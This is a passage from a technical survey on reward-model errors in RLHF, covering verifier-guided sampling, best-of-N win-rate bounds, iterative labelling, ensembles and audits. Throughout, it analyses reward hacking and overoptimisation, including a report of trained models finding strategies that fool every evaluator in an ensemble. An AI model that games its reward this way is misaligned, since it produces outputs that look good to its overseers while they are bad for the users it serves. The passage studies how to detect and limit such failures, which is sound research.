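In another example, the verifier's values are correct but one token late. The response is a string of zeros and ones, and the reward is the share of ones. The verifier's value for each partial response leaves out the latest token, so it doesn't help in choosing that token. Guided sampling therefore produces 50% ones, the same as the reference policy, instead of the correct 73%. The value does reflect whether a token was good once the next token has been added.

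The proposed algorithm, VGB, uses this information by allowing the model to delete tokens. Writing $\hat V$ for the verifier's estimate, VGB takes a random walk over partial responses:

- It adds a particular next token with a weight equal to that token's reference probability times $\hat V$ of the longer text.
- It deletes the last token with a weight equal to $\hat V$ of the current text.

If the verifier overrates a partial response, the walk enters it too often but also leaves it by deletion too often. In the long run, these effects cancel at the complete responses, and the walk visits each complete response in proportion to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\tau(x,y)$, provided that their weights are exact.

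Verifier errors then affect how long the walk takes instead of where it ends up. The simplest condition for controlling this time is that $\hat V$ is within a factor of $1+\varepsilon_V$ of the true value for every partial response. Under this condition, the walk spends at least a fraction $1/(2H(1+\varepsilon_V))$ of its time at complete responses in the long run. An error by a factor of 2 therefore at most doubles the wait. When the weights come from a reward with $\beta=0.1$, such an error is about 0.07 on the reward scale.

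A uniform condition is hard to establish for partial responses too, because developers usually fit the verifier by regression on sampled completions, which controls only the average error. Rohatgi and colleagues therefore also prove that VGB works when errors are bounded on average. This is harder to prove because the walk almost never enters a branch whose value the verifier severely underestimates, even if the branch leads to good responses. In experiments on balanced brackets and Python test cases with a trained verifier, VGB reproduced the intended distribution better than simpler sampling methods.

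These guarantees cover errors in the guidance but not in the reward. If a learned reward model supplies the final weights, VGB samples from the policy that is optimal for $\hat r$ under a KL penalty. In the A, B, C example with $\beta=0.005$, a perfect run of VGB would return C 99.9% of the time.

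## Assuming only that responses are ranked correctly

The guarantees for pessimism and chi-squared penalties require a reward model with small squared error, which developers rarely measure. They usually measure ranking accuracy, which is roughly one minus the pairwise error $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{pw}}$. Sriraman and Block find that a small pairwise error by itself guarantees a good win rate but not a good expected reward.

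### Win rate as the goal

A policy's win rate is how often its response beats a fresh response from the reference policy to the same prompt, with a tie counting as half a win:

$$R(\pi)=P\big(r^*(y)>r^*(y')\big)+\tfrac12P\big(r^*(y)=r^*(y')\big),\qquad y\sim\pi,\;y'\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}$$

Win-rate regret is the comparator's win rate minus the learned policy's win rate. Sriraman and Block prefer minimizing this regret as the goal for open-ended text because evaluations such as AlpacaEval measure how often a judge prefers one response to another.

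Win rate is an average percentile. A response that is better than 90% of the reference policy's responses wins 90% of its contests, whether it is better by a little or a lot. In the A, B, C example, the reference policy gives A (worth 0.5) and B (worth 0.9) about half the time each, and C (worth 0) once in a million. Always answering B has a win rate of 0.75, because B beats A and ties with itself. The win rate is 0.25 for always answering A and almost 0 for always answering C.

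### A coverage measure for win rate

The coverage coefficient used with squared error averages the density ratio, so one very large ratio can dominate it. Sriraman and Block replace it with a tail divergence, which counts only the part of the comparator's probability that exceeds $M$ times the reference policy's:

$$\mathcal E_M(\pi^*\|\pi_{\text{ref}})=\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\max\left\{\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}-M,\;0\right\}\right]$$

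The tail divergence at $M$ is 0 if the density ratio never exceeds $M$, and it is at most the comparator's total probability of giving responses whose ratio exceeds $M$. A comparator that gives C a tenth of the time has a coverage coefficient of 10,000, but its tail divergence at $M=10$ is just under 0.1. Tail divergence suits win rate because each comparison counts for at most one win, so failing to imitate a tenth of the comparator's responses can lower the win rate by at most 0.1.

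The measure comes from the theory of approximate sampling. Any method that imitates a comparator using only draws from the reference policy, with an error of at most $\mathcal E_M$, needs at least about $M$ draws.

### The upper bound for best-of-N

Theorem 3 of Sriraman and Block states that, up to a constant, best-of-$N$ sampling satisfies

$$\text{win-rate regret}\lesssim N\,\varepsilon_{\mathrm{pw}}\log\frac1{\varepsilon_{\mathrm{pw}}}+\mathcal E_{N/\log(1/\varepsilon_{\mathrm{pw}})}(\pi^*\|\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

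As in the bound for expected reward, there is a trade-off in $N$. The term with $N\varepsilon_{\mathrm{pw}}$ is the cost of reward hacking, and the tail divergence is the cost of drawing too few candidates to match the comparator. The proof goes from the comparator to best-of-$N$ in four steps:

1. Replace the comparator with the closest policy whose density ratio never exceeds $M$. The two policies differ in total variation by exactly $\mathcal E_M$, so their win rates differ by at most that much.
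2. Judge this capped comparator by the reward model instead of the true reward. The two disagree on a fraction $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{pw}}$ of the reference policy's pairs. The capped comparator gives each response at most $M$ times as often, so its win rate changes by at most $M\varepsilon_{\mathrm{pw}}$.
3. Compare the capped comparator with best-of-$N$, still judged by the reward model. One can imitate the capped comparator by accepting or rejecting each of $N$ draws, at a cost of at most $\frac12e^{-N/M}$. Best-of-$N$ picks the highest-scoring of the same draws, so it does at least as well.
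4. Judge best-of-$N$ by the true reward again. Its density ratio never exceeds $N$, so this costs at most $N\varepsilon_{\mathrm{pw}}$.

The total is $\mathcal E_M+(M+N)\varepsilon_{\mathrm{pw}}+\frac12e^{-N/M}$. Setting $M=N/\log(1/\varepsilon_{\mathrm{pw}})$ gives the theorem, with a slightly better bound that omits the logarithm in the reward-hacking term.

In the A, B, C example, the pairwise error is about $2\times10^{-6}$. If the comparator always answers B, a cap of $M=2$ leaves almost no tail.

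| N | Probability of C | Win-rate regret | Bound from the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.00001 | 0.0005 | 0.003 |
| 27 | 0.00003 | 0.00002 | 0.00006 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.0007 | 0.002 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.63 | 0.47 | More than 1 |

With 10 samples, most of the regret comes from the 0.1% of cases in which every candidate is A, while with 1,000 samples most of it comes from C.

If we know only the comparator's chi-squared divergence from the reference policy, the best choice of $N$ gives a win-rate regret of order $\sqrt{\varepsilon_{\mathrm{pw}}\,\chi^2(\pi^*\|\pi_{\text{ref}})}$, up to a logarithmic factor. The best possible rate for expected reward has a similar form, with squared error in place of pairwise error.

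### Could another method do better?

For any method that only samples responses and scores them, Theorem 4 gives a problem with pairwise error at most $\varepsilon$ on which the win-rate regret is at least a constant times

$$\min_{M\ge1}\left\{M\varepsilon+\mathcal E_M(\pi^*\|\pi_{\text{ref}})\right\}$$

Best-of-$N$ with a well-chosen $N$ matches this up to a logarithm, which is why Sriraman and Block call it optimal.

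In the hard problem, the reward model gives every response the same score. The true reward is 1 on a set of responses with total probability $\varepsilon$ under the reference policy and 0 elsewhere. The pairwise error is at most $\varepsilon$, because a tie counts as half a mistake and only pairs with exactly one response in the set contribute. For any method, there are responses that it produces at most twice as often as the reference policy does, and these make up at least half of the reference policy's probability. If the set with reward 1 lies among them, the method produces a response from that set at most $2\varepsilon$ of the time, while a comparator can do so $M\varepsilon$ of the time for a much larger $M$.

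Samples are still necessary even with a perfect reward model. If only the best $1/M$ of responses have any value, $N$ draws miss all of them with probability $(1-1/M)^N$, so low regret requires on the order of $M$ draws.

In both hard problems, though, the true reward takes only two values, so expected-reward regret is exactly twice win-rate regret. Huang and colleagues had already found that best-of-$N$ is near-optimal for such rewards. The new result for graded rewards is the upper bound.

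When scores never tie, a shorter argument removes coverage altogether. Judged by the reward model, the best of $N$ draws beats a fresh draw $N/(N+1)$ of the time. Step 4 of the proof costs at most $N\varepsilon_{\mathrm{pw}}$, and no comparator can win more than every contest, so

$$\text{win-rate regret}\le\frac1{N+1}+N\varepsilon_{\mathrm{pw}}$$

against any comparator at all. With a pairwise error of 0.0025 and $N=20$, this is just under 0.1. Beating the reference policy is therefore a lenient goal. A response in its top 1% already has a win rate of at least 0.99, and the best response anyone could write would add at most 0.01.

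Benchmarks often use a stronger opponent, such as GPT-4. Sriraman and Block extend the theorem to other opponents, but the extension multiplies the reward-hacking term by $L$, the largest density ratio between the opponent and the reference policy. For two separately trained models, $L$ may be very large. At the 456 nats that Ye and colleagues measured between two open chat models, it would be at least $e^{456}$. Whether a factor like this is necessary remains open.

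### Sampling from the top 1/M

Best-of-$N$ still fails when $N$ is too large, as the last row of the table shows. Sriraman and Block propose a simple variant, which draws $N$ responses, keeps the $N/M$ with the highest scores (rounded up), and returns one of these at random. With many samples, this approaches the policy that maximises expected score minus $R_{\max}$ times the tail divergence. Up to a constant, its guarantee is

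$$\text{win-rate regret}\lesssim\mathcal E_M(\pi^*\|\pi_{\text{ref}})+M\varepsilon_{\mathrm{pw}}+\frac1N$$

The reward-hacking term now depends on $M$ instead of $N$, so extra samples no longer weaken the guarantee. The $1/N$ term is the error from estimating the cutoff from a finite sample. It is calculated as if scores never tied, and many ties at the cutoff can make it larger. In the A, B, C example with $M=3$, the variant returns C about three times in a million, whether it draws a thousand samples or a million. The variant still requires choosing $M$, and Sriraman and Block expect plain best-of-$N$ to remain the usual method when very large $N$ isn't needed.

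They also prove that the chi-squared penalty can do worse than this variant by an arbitrarily large factor when win rate is the goal. This happens because the penalty uses the sizes of the scores. Suppose scores and true rewards agree and are spread evenly between 0 and 0.001, except for one response with probability 0.0001 that scores 1 but has a true reward of 0. Let the comparator draw from the 10% of responses with the highest true rewards, which gives it a win rate of 0.95.

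Sampling from the top tenth by score gives a win rate of 0.949. With a chi-squared penalty, the win rate never exceeds about 0.56 at any strength. A penalty weak enough to favour a response with reward 0.0009 over one with 0.0005 also makes the overrated response about 2,000 times as likely, so the policy gives it a fifth of the time. However, the penalty was not designed to maximise win rate, and hardly any true reward can be lost here because no response has a true reward above 0.001.

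### What win rate leaves out

Win rate ignores how much better or worse a response is, so a small pairwise error can't bound expected-reward regret. Sriraman and Block prove in Proposition 3 that, for any algorithm and any fixed $M \ge 2$, there are problems with arbitrarily small pairwise error and tail divergence but arbitrarily large expected-reward regret. Their construction needs unbounded rewards because it raises the value of the good responses as the errors shrink. With rewards between 0 and 1, it only guarantees a regret of $M\varepsilon$, which is small.

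The problem remains even when rewards are bounded. Suppose 0.1% of the reference policy's responses are excellent and worth 1, another 0.1% are mediocre and worth 0.01, and the rest are worth 0. If the reward model gives the excellent and mediocre responses the same score, above all the others, its pairwise error is one in a million.

| Policy | Win rate | Expected true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always excellent | 0.9995 | 1 |
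| Always mediocre | 0.9985 | 0.01 |

An algorithm that uses only the scores can't determine which group is which. In at least one of the two possible arrangements, it gives excellent responses at most half the time, so its expected-reward regret is at least 0.495. As both groups become rarer, the pairwise error and the bound in Theorem 3 go to zero, but this regret stays the same.

Rare disasters also barely lower the win rate. In the A, B, C example, a policy might answer B 99% of the time and otherwise give a disastrous response worth −1,000. Its win rate is 0.743, compared with 0.75 for always answering B, but its expected reward is −9.1 instead of 0.9. A disaster counts as one lost comparison, the same as a slightly clumsy reply. Maximizing win rate may be acceptable for a chat assistant that can at worst waste someone's time, but it seems the wrong goal for any system whose rare mistakes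 can do serious harm.

### Perfect ranking can still train slowly

Razin and colleagues prove that a reward model with perfect ranking is optimal for best-of-$N$, because the highest-scoring candidate in any batch is also truly the best. This holds for every $N$, and for both expected reward and win rate. But the ranking must be perfect, since a single misranked response like C is enough to ruin best-of-$N$ with a million samples.

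Even a reward model that ranks every response correctly can make reinforcement learning slow, because its scores may differ too little. If the scores have variance $V$ under the starting policy, averaged over the training prompts, Razin and colleagues prove that policy-gradient training takes time at least of order $V^{-1/3}$ to raise the true reward by a given amount. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes this minimum ten times longer. Low variance makes both the gradient and the higher derivatives small, so the gradient can't grow quickly.

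A reward model that scores one good response far above all the others can train a policy quickly, even if it ranks almost every pair wrongly. With 1,000 possible responses, such a model can rank as few as 0.2% of pairs correctly. The training time is inversely proportional to the good response's probability under the initial policy.

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the true reward. They trained five reward models on its preferences, varying the share of prompts whose responses came from the starting policy (on-policy) rather than from a public dataset, UltraFeedback (off-policy). A sixth model kept ArmoRM's ranking but had smaller gaps between its scores. After putting all the scores on a common scale, they used each reward model in three runs to train a 2.8-billion-parameter language model for six passes through the data.

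| Reward model | Variance of scores | On-policy accuracy | Off-policy accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% on-policy data | 0.630 | 0.660 | 0.630 |
| 75% | 0.616 | 0.656 | 0.732 |
| 50% | 0.555 | 0.640 | 0.758 |
| 25% | 0.438 | 0.616 | 0.754 |
| 0% | 0.314 | 0.587 | 0.762 |
| Perfect ranking, smaller gaps | 0.111 | 1 | 1 |
| True reward (ArmoRM) | 0.256 | 1 | 1 |

The model with perfect ranking and smaller gaps raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate models did. For the first couple of passes, training on a learned reward model could work better than training on the true reward. With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under the learned models and sometimes fell.

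After one pass, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with on-policy accuracy. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. These figures come from only a handful of reward models, and the negative correlation is partly a result of including a perfectly accurate model with low variance. Razin and colleagues note that accuracy doesn't always correlate negatively with success.

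High variance isn't enough either. In a second experiment with four public reward models, RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every starting policy and produced the largest rise in its own score, but the true reward did not rise to match because the model was inaccurate. The best reward model also depended on the starting policy. Multiplying all the scores by a constant raises the variance but also amplifies the noise in the estimated gradient, and it did not change the pattern in preliminary tests.

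The accuracies in the table also show a weakness in the win-rate theory. An on-policy accuracy between 0.587 and 0.660 means a pairwise error between 0.34 and 0.41, so $N\varepsilon_{\mathrm{pw}}$ exceeds 1 from $N=3$ onwards and the bound guarantees nothing. Small pairwise error therefore can't explain why best-of-$N$ often works in practice with far more samples. It presumably works because real ranking errors are not concentrated on the highest-scoring responses.

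### Which errors affect policy-gradient training

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* classifies errors by their effect on policy-gradient training. In its simplest setting, where no two responses share features, the logit of a response (the number that softmax turns into its probability) changes at the rate

$$\pi(y)\times\big(\hat r(y)-\text{the policy's current average score}\big)$$

A response therefore becomes more probable when it scores above average, and its probability rises faster if it is already common. The average score never falls during this idealised training, so a response that scores below the initial average keeps losing probability.

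| Error | Main conditions | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| A bad response scores above the best one | None | Harmful: can cause reward hacking |
| A bad response gets a middling score | It scores above the initial average and is initially more likely than the best response | Harmful: training can stall on it |
| A response gets a wrong score below the initial average | It isn't the best response, and similar responses don't pull it up | Harmless |
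| An unlikely response gets a wrong score | Its initial probability is small enough for the length of training | Harmless |
| A mediocre response gets a low score | Its true reward is above the initial average, and it is initially more likely than the best response | Helpful: training avoids stalling on it |

This explains why training on correct rewards stalled on a mediocre response in the earlier demonstration. Suppose the best response (worth 1) starts with probability 0.001, the mediocre one (worth 0.8) starts with probability 0.1, and the others are worth −1. The average reward is about −0.82, so the mediocre response's logit initially grows at a rate of 0.16 and the best response's at only 0.0018. As the mediocre response becomes more likely, the average rises towards 0.8, which leaves the best response with a small advantage and a tiny probability.

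The paper proves that when the best response starts with a small probability $p$, training on correct rewards can take time of order $p^{-14/13}$ or more, compared with at most order $p^{-1}$ when the mediocre response gets the lowest score. The difference grows without limit as $p$ shrinks, but even when $p$ is one in a million, the bounds differ only by a factor of about 3, ignoring constants. The result also assumes that responses share no features. If the best and mediocre responses have similar features, progress on one may help the other, and if their features oppose each other, training may never reach the best response.

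The categories can overlap. In the A, B, C example, C outscores the best response but is also too unlikely to affect a short run of policy-gradient training. Classifying an error also requires knowing the true reward, which developers don't know. The adjusted accuracy measure based on this classification can therefore leave out only some of the harmless errors.

### Matching the ranking assumption to the goal and the optimiser

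Perfect ranking is enough for best-of-$N$ at any $N$, whether the goal is win rate or expected reward, but real reward models don't rank perfectly. Small pairwise error is enough for best-of-$N$ with a limited $N$, or for sampling from the top $1/M$, when the goal is win rate. It supports a claim about expected reward only in special cases, such as when every response is either right or wrong. Policy-gradient training needs enough variance in the scores under the starting policy as well as accurate ranking, and measured accuracy is of little use unless the test pairs resemble that policy's own responses.

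A small pairwise error does give one guarantee for policies trained by any method. Sriraman and Block prove that a policy's true win rate differs from its win rate under the reward model by at most

$$M\varepsilon_{\mathrm{pw}}+\mathcal E_M(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

for every $M\ge1$. This could certify a trained policy that stays close to the reference policy. At the distances that Song and colleagues measured after preference training, 27 nats or more, most of a policy's probability probably lies on responses whose density ratio is in the millions or higher. The bound would then be useful only if the pairwise error were below about one in a million.

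## Collecting labels and checking accuracy on the optimised policy

Once an optimiser has produced a policy, regret depends only on that policy's responses and the comparator policy's, so a developer doesn't need a reward model that is accurate on every possible response. The developer can sample the optimised policy's responses at will and ask people to judge them.

### A loop of optimising and labelling

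Developers who collect labels in this way repeat four steps:

1. Train a policy against the current reward model.
2. Sample responses from that policy.
3. Ask people to compare these with other responses to the same prompts.
4. Refit the reward model to the comparisons and return to step 1.

In the example with responses A, B and C, the policy that maximises the faulty scores always answers C. Suppose people compare 1,000 of its answers with fresh responses from the reference policy, about half of which are B. Under the Bradley-Terry model, B should win about 355 of the roughly 500 comparisons between B and C, but the faulty reward model predicts about 238. Refitting the reward model to these comparisons corrects its score for C, so the next policy answers B and the regret falls from 0.9 to 0.

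The choice of comparison policy matters because if both responses in each pair came from a policy that always answers C, people would be comparing C with itself, and their labels would carry no information.

The loop addresses the term in the regret decomposition for how much the reward model overrates the chosen policy. When the labelled responses come from that policy, its coverage coefficient is 1, so a small average error on them means little overrating, without any assumption about density ratios.

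The reward model may still underrate the comparator. Suppose the example also has a response D that is worth 1, scores 0.3 and is as rare as C. After C's score is corrected, the policy always answers B, and further labels confirm that B is worth 0.9. The policy never produces D, so nobody judges it, and the loop stops with a regret of 0.1.

The loop of labelling, refitting and retraining also has to converge. Fresh labels describe the policy the developer has just trained, but refitting changes the scores, and the next policy may exploit a different error. With a thousand unrelated responses like C, an optimiser that always picks the top-scoring response could need a thousand rounds to correct them all.

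### A bound on the number of rounds

Ye and colleagues prove a guarantee for a version of the loop that also explores by training two policies in each round. The main policy is the one that no other policy would beat, after a KL penalty, if the current preference model were correct. The other, called the enhancer, makes the outcome of a comparison with the main policy as uncertain as possible given the data. People then compare one response from each. In the example, producing D would add to this uncertainty, because the existing labels do not determine how D compares with B.

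The number of rounds depends on the eluder coefficient $d$, which limits how often a preference model that fits the earlier data can still make large errors on new responses. The ratio for each round is the largest error a candidate preference model could make on the new pair of policies, relative to its error on the earlier data. The coefficient is the largest possible sum of the squares of these ratios, with each square capped at 1. If $T$ is at least $2d$, the average square over $T$ rounds is at most 1/2, so in at least one round the error on the new policies is no larger than the error on the earlier data, which is limited by fitting the model to the labels.

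The theorem requires $T\ge2d$ rounds with

$$m=\frac{18\,T\log(2T|\mathcal P|/\delta)}{\epsilon^2}$$

comparisons in each, where $|\mathcal P|$ is the number of candidate preference models. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the main policy of some round is then within $\epsilon$ of the best achievable result against its strongest opponent. The developer still has to find that round, for which the algorithm uses a validation set. For a coefficient of 10, a million candidates, $\delta=0.01$ and $\epsilon=0.1$, the formula gives 20 rounds of about 800,000 comparisons, or 16 million in total.

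This result relies on exploration instead of coverage of the comparator, but it still assumes realisability, meaning that the true preferences are among the candidates. It also requires the coefficient to be small. For Bradley-Terry rewards that are linear in known features, the coefficient is roughly the number of features, up to a logarithm and a factor that grows exponentially with the reward range. For a large neural network, it could be enormous.

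The guarantee also concerns preferences rather than reward. If the KL penalty is negligible, people prefer the policy's response to any competitor's at least $50\%-\epsilon$ of the time. Under Bradley-Terry with rewards between 0 and 1, this also limits regret. If the competitor always gives the best response, its reward exceeds the policy's by a gap $g$ between 0 and 1, and it wins with probability at least $0.5+0.231g$. It wins at most $50\%+\epsilon$ of the time overall, so the average gap is at most $\epsilon/0.231$, or about $4.3\epsilon$.

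No one can search all policies for the most uncertain one, so in their experiment Ye and colleagues let the enhancer return the best of four responses from the main policy. This method searches for better responses close to the current policy and would hardly ever find D. Even so, after three rounds starting from a 7-billion-parameter model, the resulting policy won 78% of comparisons against one trained by identity preference optimisation on a fixed dataset. On AlpacaEval 2, with GPT-4 as both judge and opponent, its win rate was 17.7%, compared with 9.4% for the policy trained on the fixed dataset.

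The 78% comes from the same preference model that supplied the labels, so the AlpacaEval result is better evidence. The iterative method also used more labels per prompt, because choosing the best of four responses requires several comparisons. The experiment therefore doesn't separate the benefit of fresh labels from the benefit of more labels.

### Using imperfect reward models to decide what to label

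Developers often have other reward models, such as ones trained for another language or a related task. Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?*, use such models to choose which responses people judge. An error in one of these models can waste labels, but it doesn't enter the final reward model, which they fit to human comparisons.

Their method relies on a link between a policy's value and its coverage. Let $J_\beta(\pi)$ be a policy's expected true reward minus $\beta$ times its KL divergence from the reference policy, and let $\pi^*_\beta$ be the policy that maximises this. If true rewards lie between 0 and $R$, and no density ratio to the reference policy is above $e^{R/\beta}$ or below $e^{-R/\beta}$, then

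$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi^*_\beta}\left[\frac{\pi^*_\beta(y\mid x)}{\pi(y\mid x)}\right]\le1+\kappa\big(e^{2R/\beta}\big)\,\frac{J_\beta(\pi^*_\beta)-J_\beta(\pi)}{\beta},\qquad \kappa(z)=\frac{(z-1)^2}{z-1-\log z}$$

with both sides averaged over prompts. A policy that is nearly optimal for the penalised objective must therefore give the optimal policy's responses reasonably often, so collecting data from it also covers the comparator. Without the penalty this fails. A policy that always answers B is only 0.1 worse than one that always answers D, yet it never produces D.

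The strength of this link depends heavily on $\beta$. With $R=1$ and a policy whose value is 0.05 below the optimum, the coverage coefficient is at most about 1.5 at $\beta=1$. At $\beta=0.1$, the bound is about 240 million, only half of what the limits on the density ratios imply by themselves. The policy would have to be within about $2\times10^{-10}$ of the optimum to bring this bound down to 2.

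The algorithm uses some of its labels for ordinary online learning and the rest on responses from the candidate policy with the highest estimated value. The candidates are the optimal policy for each imperfect reward model and one policy distilled from the human labels collected so far. If the best of $W$ imperfect models leads to a policy $\Delta$ short of the optimum, total regret over $T$ comparisons is at most of order $W\sqrt T$ while $T$ is below $W^2/\Delta^2$. For four models and a gap of 0.1, this bound applies to about the first 1,600 comparisons, ignoring constants.

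Later, the distilled policy takes over, and total regret eventually grows like $\sqrt T$ regardless of the number of possible responses or the complexity of the policy class, so the average regret per comparison shrinks like $1/\sqrt T$. However, the hidden constants and the time needed to reach this stage can be exponential in $R/\beta$, so the result concerns large $\beta$ or very long runs.

The practical version chooses among policies by their win rate against the current one, which is easier to estimate than their value. Huang and colleagues tested it by training an 80-million-parameter model to summarise news articles, with a larger reward model in place of human judges. Over three rounds, the model won 52.1%, 53.3% and 54.0% of comparisons against a model trained the same way without the imperfect models, with margins of error between 1.2 and 1.6 points. It was about even with a model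 trained using only the best imperfect model. So the method found a good source of responses without the best one being specified in advance, but it improved only slightly on ordinary online training.

### Experiments with refreshed reward models

In their 2022 experiments, Gao, Schulman and Hilton kept the reward model fixed during optimisation. True reward eventually fell less when the reward model was larger, but *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) argues that scaling up isn't always feasible, since reward models usually start from language models that already required extensive pretraining.

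Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested whether refreshing the reward model solves the problem. They ran four rounds with a 410-million-parameter policy, reward models of 70 and 160 million parameters, and a 7-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judges. In each round, they collected comparisons on 1,000 instructions and trained the policy for 6,000 steps. They ran nearly every configuration with eight random seeds.

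The reward models became more robust and the true reward rose over successive rounds. For most methods the gains diminished after three rounds, and slight overoptimisation remained in every design after four. Restarting each round from the original fine-tuned model was robust, while policies that continued from an earlier round often failed to recover from early overoptimisation.

Refitting the reward model to the comparisons from all rounds together helped most. The A, B, C example suggests why. The first round's labels show that C is bad, and the next policy answers B. A reward model trained from scratch on only the second round's labels would have no data on C and could overrate it again, and the third policy would then answer C.

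Pooling can make the reward model less accurate on the policy's current responses if the true reward lies outside the model class. In the earlier example of response length, the true reward peaks at 100 words, but the reward model can only fit a straight line. If the policy's responses are spread evenly between 100 and 150 words, a line fitted to them slopes downwards and correctly gives shorter responses higher reward. If the developer pools them with earlier data spread evenly from 0 to 100 words, the line slopes upwards and the policy's responses keep getting longer.

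Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) point out in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that, in ordinary RLHF, a misspecified reward model fitted to the starting policy's responses generally isn't the best fit for the optimised policy's responses, even with unlimited data. They address this without new labels by refitting the reward model to the old comparisons, weighting each by how much more often the current policy would produce that pair than the starting policy would. The weight is the product of the two responses' density ratios.

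The weighted fit provably approaches the best fit for the current policy as the number of comparisons grows, but the bound on its error is proportional to the largest weight. Suppose no density ratio exceeds 10, so no weight exceeds 100, and rewards lie between 0 and 1. With 100,000 comparisons and 95% confidence, one term of the bound is already about 1.1, while the loss on a single pair can't exceed 1.31. The bound is too loose to guarantee anything when the policy has moved as far from the one that generated the comparisons as it does in practical RLHF.

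The method nevertheless beat standard RLHF and DPO in Ackermann and colleagues' summarisation and chat experiments. They refit the reward model only after a fixed number of policy updates, and they mention that raising the weights to a power below 1 reduces the variance but adds some bias. Reweighting adds no information about responses like C beyond what the old comparisons contain.

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* refreshes the reward model with less work by feeding it the policy's internal activations and training a small added component in every round. This helps the reward model track changes in the policy. People still have to judge the new responses for the labels to correct a mistaken preference.

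### Ensembles and the errors they share

Instead of collecting more labels, a developer can train several reward models, called an ensemble, and treat their disagreement as a warning. The optimiser can then use their average score, their lowest score, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement. The last two are forms of pessimism. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes ensembles as a common way to build uncertainty estimates into reward modelling.

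Suppose two reward models score C at 1 and a third scores it at 0.2, while all three score B at 0.9. The average score of C is 0.73 and the lowest is 0.2, so either rule picks B. If all three score C at 1, the penalty for disagreement is zero and every rule picks C.

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023) found that ensembles of reward models reduced reward hacking in language models. The ensembles generalised better when their members came from different pretraining runs than when the members differed only in fine-tuning. But some kinds of reward hacking persisted because all the members made similar errors.

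Arithmetic shows how little a larger ensemble can do about this. Suppose each reward model's error has a shared part with standard deviation 0.3 and an independent part with standard deviation 0.4. When errors are Gaussian with mean zero, the average overrating of the best of $N$ candidates is at most $\sqrt{2\log N}$ times the standard deviation of the error in the combined score. For $N=100$ this gives:

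| Reward models averaged | Standard deviation of the combined error | Bound on average overrating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.52 |
| 4 | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| Unlimited | 0.30 | 0.91 |

Averaging four models removes most of the error that averaging can remove. Disagreement between the ensemble's members doesn't reveal the remaining error, because a shared error doesn't affect the differences between their scores. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* develops this argument for general correlations between judges, bounding both the overrating and the regret of the selected response. The bounds depend on the part of the joint error that survives averaging rather than on the number of judges.

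More recent evidence supports this. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trains a language model on evaluations by language models instead of on correct answers. With a single evaluator, accuracy on grade-school mathematics at first improved and later collapsed. An ensemble of evaluators made the reward smoother, but accuracy still collapsed late in training while the ensemble's reward rose. The trained model had apparently found strategies that scored well with all the evaluators.

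Wolf and colleagues also tried ensembles of the reward models from successive rounds, taking either the average or the lowest of their scores, but pooling the data helped more. This is consistent with the arithmetic, because new labels on C can correct an error that every reward model shares.

### Auditing the final policy

Once training is over, a developer can ask people to score a fresh sample of the policy's responses. If the true reward lies between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality gives the number of labels that puts the sample mean within $t$ of the policy's true mean with probability at least $1-\delta$:

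$$n\ge\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2t^2}$$

For $t=0.05$ and 95% confidence, this is $3.69/0.005$, or about 740 labels. Reducing the error to 0.01 takes about 18,400 labels, because the number is proportional to the inverse square of the error. The number doesn't depend on how many responses the model could write, how the developer trained it or how far it has moved from the reference policy.

The audit also gives an upper bound on regret without any assumption about the reward model or coverage. If the measured mean is 0.9, the true mean is at least 0.85, and no comparator can score above 1, so the regret is at most 0.15. An audit can therefore show that a policy is good enough, but it doesn't show how to improve a policy with a mean of 0.5.

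These labels must be new. A developer who uses them to refit the reward model needs another sample to test the resulting policy. Choosing the best of 20 policies by their audits takes about 1,340 labels per policy to get all 20 estimates within 0.05 of their true values. The prompts must also resemble those the policy receives in use. The audit can't reveal mistakes that all raters share.

If people instead compare the policy's responses with those of a fixed opponent, 740 comparisons estimate the win rate to the same precision, but the estimate has all the limits of win rate as a measure.

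A different calculation applies to failures, such as responses that give dangerous medical advice. If a policy fails with probability $p$, then $m$ independent responses contain no failure with probability $(1-p)^m$. That probability is below 5% when $p$ exceeds roughly $3/m$. If a sample of 740 responses contains no failures, the failure rate is therefore below about 0.4%, with 95% confidence.

Neither calculation rules out rarer failures. A policy that fails once in 1,000 responses has a 48% chance of showing no failures in an audit of 740. On a scale from 0 to 1, those failures lower the mean by at most 0.001, which is too small to detect with a margin of 0.05. A developer would need about 3 million labels, with no failures among them, to show that a policy fails less than once in a million responses. Even at a failure rate just under 0.4%, an assistant that writes a million responses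 a day would fail nearly 4,000 times a day.

The mean is hard to estimate when failures are extremely bad. If a disaster scores −1,000 and ordinary responses score between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality requires about 740 million labels for a margin of 0.05, because the number needed grows with the square of the range of scores.

AISI says the loop itself has the same limit, since online training "only provides an average-case regret bound: single errors could still occur." This matters most where one error could cause large-scale harm. AISI's open questions include whether a system could apply online training methods to candidate actions before taking them, and whether it could decline unsafe or uncertain requests without losing the regret guarantee.

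The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends evaluating the final system with adversarial prompts and safety tests as well as held-out human judgments. A targeted search can find failures that a random sample of the same size would miss. But if the search finds no failures, the failure rate is still unknown, since the testers may have looked in the wrong places.

### Replacing "every input" with "almost every input"

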